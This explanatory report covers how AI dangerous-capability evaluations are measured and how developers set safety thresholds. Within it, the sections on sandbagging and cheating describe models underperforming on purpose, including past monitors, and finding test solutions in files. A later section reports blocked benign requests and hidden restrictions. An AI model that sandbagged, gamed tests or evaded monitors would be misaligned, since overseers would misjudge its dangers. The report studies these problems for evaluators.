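The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten runs.

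*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results for other models. The table adds a 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true success rate, calculated with the exact Clopper–Pearson method.

| Model | Full completions | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
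| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Ten runs give a very imprecise estimate of a model's true success rate. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is two successes in ten runs, while the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three in ten. Chance alone could explain that difference, and even the difference between two and six. If two equally capable models had ten runs each and eight successes in total, the successes would be split at least that unevenly about 17 percent of the time.

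Small samples can make a model look more or less capable than it is, but a developer who treats zero successes as proof that the model can't do the task can only err by underestimating it. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten test runs 35 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 50 attempts with this model on similar networks would almost certainly get into at least one.

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by counting partial progress. A developer who looked only at full completions would have seen no improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because both scored zero. But the average number of steps completed rose from 11 to 16 between them, and then to 22 with Mythos Preview.

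Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once the lower end of the interval for its success rate is above zero. A single success in any number of runs is enough to meet this condition, so the number of runs largely decides the outcome. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would trigger the safeguards 40 percent of the time in ten runs and 92 percent of the time in 50. Anterola and colleagues say that testers should fix the number in advance, but a developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would ask for a small one.

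### How hard the testers try

A test result also depends on how much help the model gets. Testers choose the prompt, the software tools and the budget, usually measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Anterola and colleagues report that raising the token budget on The Last Ones from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no plateau. A 59 percent gain would take a model from an average of 10 steps to about 16. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) later found, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, that while three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, two had levelled off. One was an older model that had got stuck early, and the other was the later version of Mythos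 Preview, which was already completing most of the steps.

The effect of a larger token budget varies a lot between tests. McFadyen and colleagues gave models ten times the usual budget on a set of hard mathematics problems, and scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average. On a medical test, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added only 0.3 points. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. Newer models tend to make better use of a large budget, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate their capabilities by more than it did for older models.

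The benefit of a larger computing budget also depends on feedback. On a general knowledge test, a larger budget added about 15 points if the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and about 8 points if they didn't. Hackers often get this feedback because they can see whether they have got in. A novice in a laboratory may have to wait days to learn that a step has failed. Extra computing therefore probably helps a hacker more than someone attempting biology, and evaluators shouldn't apply a correction measured in one field to the other.

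Testers sometimes limit a model's token budget on purpose. The AI Security Institute allows only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter cyber tasks, to compare new models with old ones, and says that this understates what the models can do. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a developer shouldn't use the same score to argue that a model is harmless. Attackers don't face a limit this low, and a larger budget is not expensive. In the institute's most recent test, a typical successful attack by the strongest model cost $168.

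### Underperforming and cheating

A model might also do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed selectively when researchers told them to, and others in which some models did so without being told. If a model did this in a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would underestimate the danger, possibly by a lot.

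Researchers study how to uncover hidden abilities by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They know what the model can do, so they can measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers without the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews this work. Further training can bring back hidden abilities, but detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity work better on some models than others and often miss kinds of deception they weren't built for.

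*Below-Chance Blindness* tried a method that psychologists use to catch patients who fake memory loss. On a four-option multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 percent right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 percent right on a long test almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to do badly, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Their scores could then stay close to chance, where the method can't distinguish deliberate failure from ignorance.

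This is the hardest gap in the table to quantify. None of these experiments measures it for a developer's own model. Trainers choose how a password-locked model hides its abilities, and a model that learned to underperform on its own might hide them differently.

Cheating can inflate a model's score. For example, a model may find the solution in the test's files instead of carrying out the attack. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five recent models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of cyber test runs without being prompted to. If every such run counted as a success and would otherwise have failed, scores would be up to 14 percentage points too high. The real error is probably smaller, since some cheating attempts fail and testers catch others.

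### Stand-in tasks

Stand-in tasks leave out some of the difficulty of a real attack. The Last Ones, for example, has no security staff watching the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to get. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

The AI Security Institute then built a harder test, called Zero Energy. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test took five months to build and that the institute expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that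 finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 74 percent, so the small number of runs hardly matters here.

Zero Energy still leaves out part of a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team defended the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. This was the right way to measure the model's ability, but it means the results don't show what the public can do with the released product.

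Nobody yet knows how much difference active defenders would make. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need them because simpler settings have become too easy for the models. But such tests are much more expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Other difficult tests already give a more mixed picture than Zero Energy, which on its own might lead a developer to think there was nothing left to measure. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems. Its predecessor had solved 34.

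### Written tests and laboratory work

The gap between a test and the real task is easiest to see in biology, where knowing what to do is only part of the job. By mid-2025, the best language models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could use that ability in practice.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 volunteers to work with or without AI models and gave them 39 four-hour sessions for tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the volunteers the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

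The completion rate for the three core tasks was 5.2 percent with models and 6.6 percent without, a ratio of 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Biology experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help, predicting success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

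The results show signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and for 21 of them, more people in the model group reached the step. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, which could matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks.

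Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on written tests, including one on planning how to assemble DNA, but the models gave their worst advice on assembling DNA. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Four in ten people in the model group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

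A written test can therefore make a model look much more dangerous than it is in a novice's hands. But the trial doesn't provide a way to convert a test score into a novice's chance of success, and it has biases in both directions. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and separated them from one another. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and put the whole process together, so the trial probably overstates how many novices would succeed. However, the volunteers could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in using the models. A determined attacker could avoid all three limits.

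### What an old trial can show about new models

The volunteers who had AI used models from the summer of 2025. The internet group's results are still useful because they don't depend on which models existed. About one novice in fifteen in that group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI. The trial also identified steps where people got stuck, so a developer can check whether a new model would help with those steps.

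The upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. If newer models give better advice, the true uplift may now be well above that limit, and the old data can't show by how much.

Cyber tests show how quickly such a limit can become outdated. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two models released that spring exceeded that trend. At that pace, the length would have grown roughly tenfold in the sixteen months since the laboratory trial. Help with laboratory work may well improve more slowly, since a novice still has to learn to handle cells and equipment. Even so, the old result may no longer hold, which is a reason to repeat the trial with current models.

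### Who the attacker is

Most tests measure how much a model helps one kind of user, or involve no users. Anterola and colleagues divide cyber attackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in large numbers to government-backed teams. The same model could help one tier a great deal and another hardly at all.

Suppose 90 novices and 10 trained scientists attempt an attack. Without a model, each novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and each scientist a 1 in 50 chance. The scientists account for 0.2 of the 0.29 expected successes, or about two thirds. A trial that recruits only novices would measure the model's effect on the group responsible for the other third.

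It isn't clear which way this biases the estimate. Trained people have less to learn from a model, but they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues also cite other studies in which AI sped up experienced researchers' work. Using the models more heavily didn't make the volunteers in the trial more successful at growing cells, which suggests that access alone isn't enough.

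An attacker's skill matters less when the model does the work itself. In the Zero Energy runs, no human helped the model after it started, so an unskilled attacker could in principle get the same result as an expert. This makes a cyber test a better guide to misuse by novices than a written biology test is. Someone would still have to give the model access to a target and get past its safeguards.

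### After release

A developer tests a model at one moment, but people may use it for years. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that most audits ignore how much attackers can improve a model-based hacking tool through trial and error. Cyber attacks suit this approach because attackers can easily check whether a change worked and have a financial reason to keep trying.

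New tools can also make up for a model's weaknesses. Since the laboratory trial, developers have released specialised biology systems that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, which the general models often got wrong.

The developer may also change the model. One version of Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones three times, and the next version completed it six times. The increase could be luck, but the later version also completed a second range that the earlier one never finished. A developer that keeps training a model after testing it therefore can't rely on the old score, even if the model's name stays the same.

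These gains are larger when the weights are public, because anyone can then train the model further and remove its safeguards. But public models also reduce the uplift from closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that the public-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. An old estimate can therefore understate a model's capabilities while overstating the uplift it provides.

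### Passing and failing

When a model takes over a test network, this shows that it can take over similar networks, unless it cheated or benefited from a mistake in the setup. Testers can check the record of the run for both, and they don't need to ask whether a better prompt would have helped. The result alone doesn't establish how well the model would do against better-defended networks.

A model may fail an evaluation because it lacks the ability, or because the testers used a poor prompt, too small a budget or too few runs. The testers can't learn from the record of a failed run which prompt would have worked. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute noted that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came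 first. A later version of the model completed the range in three of ten runs.

Developers often cite a model's failures in capability evaluations to argue that it needs no extra safeguards. Shah and colleagues call it naive to assume that outsiders can't cause harm in reality just because a developer's own testers can't cause it in a test, since an attacker may put in much more effort. They suggest giving testers advantages that attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

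A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence of a real limit if another model has passed under the same conditions, because that shows the test is solvable. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Sol's failures still don't show what it could do with a larger budget or better tools.

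## How AI developers and regulators act on uncertain capability now

A developer's safety policy has to cover cases where tests leave it unclear whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Some policies apply stronger safeguards unless the developer can show the model is below the threshold. Google also sets a warning level below each threshold. Anthropic has added safeguards against a danger even though it judged that its model had not crossed the relevant threshold. European Union rules call for a safety margin but don't specify its size.

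### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, promised that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy required stronger protections once a model reached a threshold. Anthropic explained at the release that the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Under this rule, a developer can't cite a lack of evidence as a reason to withhold safeguards.

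Part of the evidence on Opus 4 came from a trial in which volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders scored plans written with the model about two and a half times as high as plans written with only the internet. Anthropic later wrote that because of results like this, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

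Someone with a written plan for a weapon is still far from having one. But even if Anthropic had waited until 2026 for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, it still could not have ruled out uplift.

Anthropic aimed the new safeguards narrowly at long, multi-step help with weapons and at "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards consistently enough to extract that kind of help. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It offered rewards to outsiders who found weaknesses, and it checked that the model did not need the next level of protection. The company could act quickly because it had started preparing when it released its previous model, since it already thought the next one might need stronger safeguards. It did not define "sufficiently far below" numerically.

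OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level, including classifiers that ran all the time, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had announced in June that its models were approaching the High threshold and that it was strengthening its safeguards.

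The most recent prominent case concerns cyber attacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general instruction.

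Without waiting for more evidence, OpenAI isolated the environments in which staff tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and protected the weights more closely. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. While working on that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating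 system. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" such systems, so the conclusion still involved some judgement.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that refuses more often, and even more broadly for accounts that look risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. On tests that tried to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, so the share that got through fell about fivefold, before counting the classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI gave no figure for how large a reduction a Critical model needs.

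When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it too labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards as if the model had reached it. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it did this with its August 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model was below the threshold.

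The doubt about Astra lasted less than a month, and Google eventually cleared Deep Think. Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 has carried over to its successors. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the same threshold. Cyber tests can resolve such doubts faster because a model can attack a real browser in a laboratory, while nobody can ethically let a novice try to make a weapon.

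None of the three companies has published how sure it must be before it considers a threshold ruled out. The required confidence greatly affects how often the rule applies. To be 95 percent confident that a model completes some attack less than once in 20 attempts, a developer would need to see 59 failures in a row. For less than once in 100 attempts, it would need 299. A developer could require ten failures or 299 and say in either case that it follows a "cannot rule out" rule.

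Dangerous capabilities may also become harder to rule out. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A low score from such a model is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, although the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own.

### Warning levels below the threshold

Google also uses early-warning levels, which it calls alert thresholds. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines them as levels at which a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. They can be based on test scores, expert judgement or other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards.

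The definition implies that the gap between the warning level and the threshold, which Google calls a "safety buffer," should be at least as large as the progress models could make between assessments. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. A company that measured capability this way and assessed its models every six months would have to set the warning at about 40 percent of the threshold. It would have to set it lower still to allow for faster than average progress or for abilities its tests had missed.

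Google gives no number for its own buffer. It says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the real threshold, Google may respond by moving the alert threshold instead.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and then Gemini 3 Pro all reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity, and each time Google concluded that the model was below the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set and none of the 13 in a newer set. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution, before it thought they were strictly necessary, which is what the alert was meant to achieve. But all three models fell between the two thresholds, so the alert did little to distinguish them.

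Google's biology results show how much an alert depends on where the company sets the threshold. Deep Think reached Google's original alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google then revised its framework to focus more directly on the harm a model would cause in the real world. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. The revision may well be an improvement, since Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices. But the alert threshold isn't numerical, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was safer or the threshold was higher. Google kept its safeguards in this area too.

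In April 2026 Google added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. The level for these weapons covers attacks that would cause "significant but not severe" harm. Before releasing a model that reaches it, Google must apply safeguards and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model reaches the higher threshold, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the company's newest model against both levels.

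*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, describes the new levels as an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This matters partly because Google allows itself to conclude that its own model adds little risk if another company's public model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker could use the other model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

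### Safeguards for a threshold the model has not crossed

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and its higher threshold concerns models that could replace the experts needed for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged its best model, Opus 4.6, to be below the higher threshold. The only measure the report listed against novel weapons was to keep monitoring what Anthropic's models could do.

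In the system card for Mythos 5, which followed in June, Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models." It placed the model "near the border."

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without specialists in plant disease beat all three teams with them. This suggests that the model can replace some specialist knowledge, but there were only six teams. All of them used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have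 been without it.

Other results suggested more limited capability. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely came up with anything really new. It also continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work.

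Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It kept the biology block on the public version, Fable 5, and allowed only vetted users to access the model without it. It kept these restrictions for Mythos 5.1, which it also judged below the threshold. It did not strengthen its protection of the weights to match. Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were currently making this a priority.

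In the same system card, Anthropic uses opposite burdens of proof for the two thresholds. For known weapons, it would treat Mythos 5 as over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary." For novel weapons, it treated the model as below the threshold because the evidence that it had crossed was incomplete. A model near a threshold is not "sufficiently far below" it, so the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 would have put Mythos 5 over the novel-weapons threshold too.

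gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* summarises an essay from the online forum LessWrong that explains why such judgements lean toward "not crossed." The higher threshold covers the whole process of developing and using a new weapon. To show that a model has crossed it, a developer would need evidence on nearly every step, while one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it has not. No ethical developer will ever test the whole process, so some step will always be in doubt.

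Anthropic and OpenAI also adjust their test results in opposite directions. Anthropic gave less weight to Mythos 5's high scores because AI systems often do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. Both reasons are sound, but neither company says how large its correction should be, so nobody can tell which effect is larger.

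### The margin that the European Union requires

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires them to define measurable tiers of risk and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

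The Code also lists what the margin must account for. The model may become more capable after the assessment, and attackers may get around the safeguards or switch them off. The assessment may also be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and past inaccuracy in similar assessments is a reason to suspect this. These factors cover most of the gaps between tests and real attacks. Accounting for past accuracy is close to what toxicologists call coverage, since a developer could check how often its earlier estimates were too low and by how much.

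The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or require it to be a number. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to meet the Code's requirements, promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example: the company has treated models as having reached a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Google likewise describes a safety margin that reflects the limits of its tests and threat analysis, then gives the "cannot rule out" label as the result. Both companies thus use a yes-or-no rule to meet a requirement that seems to call for an amount.

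Measure 4.1 also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI lists three tiers for cyber attacks, and it defines the highest in almost the same words as the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. OpenAI therefore needs a fourth, higher tier to satisfy the Code for Astra and its successors.

### Confidence intervals and lower thresholds

In their 2025 recommendations from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman and colleagues propose two more specific ways to build in a margin. The first is to set thresholds at a "substantial" level of risk, which leaves some room before the worst outcomes. This works much like Google's alert threshold, except that safeguards become mandatory at the lower level. It has the same weakness, because the size of the margin depends on how far "substantial" risk is from the worst outcomes, and people can interpret those terms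 differently.

The second proposal is to test further whenever the confidence interval around a result overlaps the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate at taking over a simulated network. A model that succeeds in two of ten runs has a 95 percent interval of 3 to 56 percent, which includes the threshold, so the developer has to keep testing. If it then succeeds in ten of 50 runs, the interval shrinks to 10 to 34 percent, and the model passes because the whole interval is below the threshold.

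Like a benchmark dose, and unlike the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose, this one rewards larger studies, because testing less makes an overlap more likely. But the interval reflects only random variation between runs. It would be just as narrow if the testers had used a poor prompt or an unrealistic task in all 50 runs. More testing also takes time, and the recommendation would protect nobody if a developer released the model with its ordinary safeguards during the extra tests. The recommendation works best with a "cannot rule out" rule that keeps the stronger safeguards on until the interval no longer overlaps the threshold.

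### A switch or a factor

In toxicology, a default uncertainty factor has a stated size and shrinks step by step as manufacturers fill gaps in the evidence. None of the rules that AI developers use today has both features.

| Rule | What triggers stronger safeguards | Stated size of the margin | What better evidence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | The developer can't show that the model is below the threshold | None | Nothing, until it clears the model |
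| Google's alert threshold | The model reaches a warning level below the threshold | A "safety buffer" with no number | Google may move the warning level |
| Mythos 5 and novel weapons | Anthropic is concerned although it judges the model to be below the threshold | None | No rule stated |
| EU Measure 4.1 | The risk is unacceptable once the margin is included | "Appropriate" | Depends on how the company defines the margin |
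| Berkeley interval rule | The interval overlaps the threshold, which triggers more testing | The width of the interval | The margin shrinks with each run |

"Cannot rule out" is purely a switch. Google's alert threshold is also a switch, but its distance from the real threshold is a margin that could work like a default factor if Google published it. The Berkeley interval is the closest to a calculated margin, though it covers only one source of error. Measure 4.1 could support either a switch or a margin.

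Speed is a large part of the case for the switch. OpenAI needed only a few days of testing to decide that it could not rule out a Critical model, while the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. A developer using the switch only has to admit that it doesn't know how many attackers there are or how much a model helps each of them, and doesn't have to estimate either.

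A switch is also easier for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a company has said it cannot rule out that its model has reached a threshold, and whether it then applied the safeguards it promised for that level. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, also provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports. A calculated margin would give reviewers more to examine, but it would let the company choose more assumptions in its favour, as the consultants did with GenX.

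Many safeguards are also hard to apply by degrees. A company either vets its users or doesn't, and it is unclear what making an access programme "three times stricter" would mean. Mistakes in the cautious direction can be undone. Google, for example, can lift the extra safeguards on Deep Think once it has better evidence.

The main objection to turning on safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability is that models with very different risks get the same safeguards. Suppose one model has a 5 percent chance of being over a capability threshold and another has an 80 percent chance. The developer can't rule out that either model is over it, so it treats them alike. If the two would do equal harm once over the threshold, the expected harm from the second is 16 times as great, and it would need safeguards 16 times as strict to bring the risk down to the same level.

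Anthropic put Mythos 5 over the threshold for known weapons partly because it performed strongly compared with earlier models that the company had not been able to rule out. By that reasoning, once one model is in doubt, every stronger model is too, and test scores hardly matter. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and lower than an earlier model's score. The company reasonably attributed the drop to shorter answers. Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as over the same threshold. The threshold still separates these models from older ones such as Sonnet 4, which had only the basic protections in February, but it no longer separates leading models from one another.

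Keeping the same safeguards on for as long as a capability is uncertain also weakens the reason to measure it. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff, but chemical manufacturers have the opposite incentive, because better data can reduce the default safety factor applied to their product. An AI developer gains nothing from a study that halves the uncertainty, because the safeguards stay the same until the uncertainty is gone.

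Developers have responded mainly by adding more capability thresholds. Anthropic has a second threshold above the first, and Google has added a new level below its old one. The LessWrong essay summarised by gentic.news proposes warning levels between the existing thresholds. Each would depend on a measurable result, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The company would commit to the trigger points before seeing the results and would then have to justify any decision not to strengthen its safeguards.

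With enough levels, a set of on-off thresholds starts to work like a safety margin that shrinks as uncertainty falls, so a developer that resolved half of its doubt might move down a level. This only helps if the safeguards differ noticeably between levels. Otherwise the developer records its uncertainty in more detail but keeps the same protections. The levels also need to be far enough apart for tests to distinguish them, and ten test runs per model would often be too few.

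## What excess caution costs and how to weigh it

How large a margin a developer should add depends partly on the drawbacks of the extra caution. Companies published some figures on these drawbacks in 2026, often while announcing that they had reduced them.

### Blocked requests and lost performance

In its August 2026 update on Fable 5, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of biology requests that it deliberately blocks even though they are very likely benign. At launch this margin covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic could shrink it in August because the retrained classifier was better at distinguishing benign requests from dual-use ones. But Anthropic gave no figure for how many dangerous requests either version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the less restrictive safeguard is also weaker.

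Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar change in cybersecurity. Programmers who use the company's coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that now allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. The percentage doesn't show how many interventions remain or how many of those are mistakes. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the general models as having safeguards that "block most cyber work."

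Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them shows more directly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, the model scored 60.9 percent as Mythos and 55.8 percent as Fable. A weaker model took over when Fable's safeguards intervened. The stricter safeguards therefore seem to have prevented the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, though some of the gap could be chance. The previous public model, Fable 5, scored 42.0 percent, so users were still much better off with Fable 5.1.

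Biologists lose more. Fable passes professional biology requests, such as protein design, to Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, a first step in developing many drugs, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical protein design. Opus can also design proteins to some extent, so the loss is smaller than this comparison suggests, but Anthropic did not report how well Opus does it. In August Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project while still limiting those in biology and chemistry to Opus.

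Security defenders have a different problem, because their work often looks like an attack. Someone who finds a flaw may need to write a working exploit to prove the flaw matters, and Fable 5.1 also passes that task to Opus. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses."

### Computing, delay and privacy

Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring its research workloads takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored, or about one extra machine for every five. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster. Monitoring takes about a sixth of the total for the workloads it covers, and it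 doesn't cover all of them. According to eWeek, OpenAI said it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

Delays may have been a greater burden on OpenAI than the monitoring. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many of the paused Astra workloads had not restarted. OpenAI took these steps largely to stop its models from misbehaving during research, so they are only a rough guide to the burden of keeping customers from misusing a finished product.

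Conservative safeguards can also reduce customers' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic kept all traffic on these models for 30 days. With Fable 5.1, it began exempting eligible customers while it prepared a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

Developers can't count mistaken restrictions that users don't notice. Fable 5 at first restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. A visible block is more annoying, but users can report it if it is a mistake.

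### Users who go elsewhere

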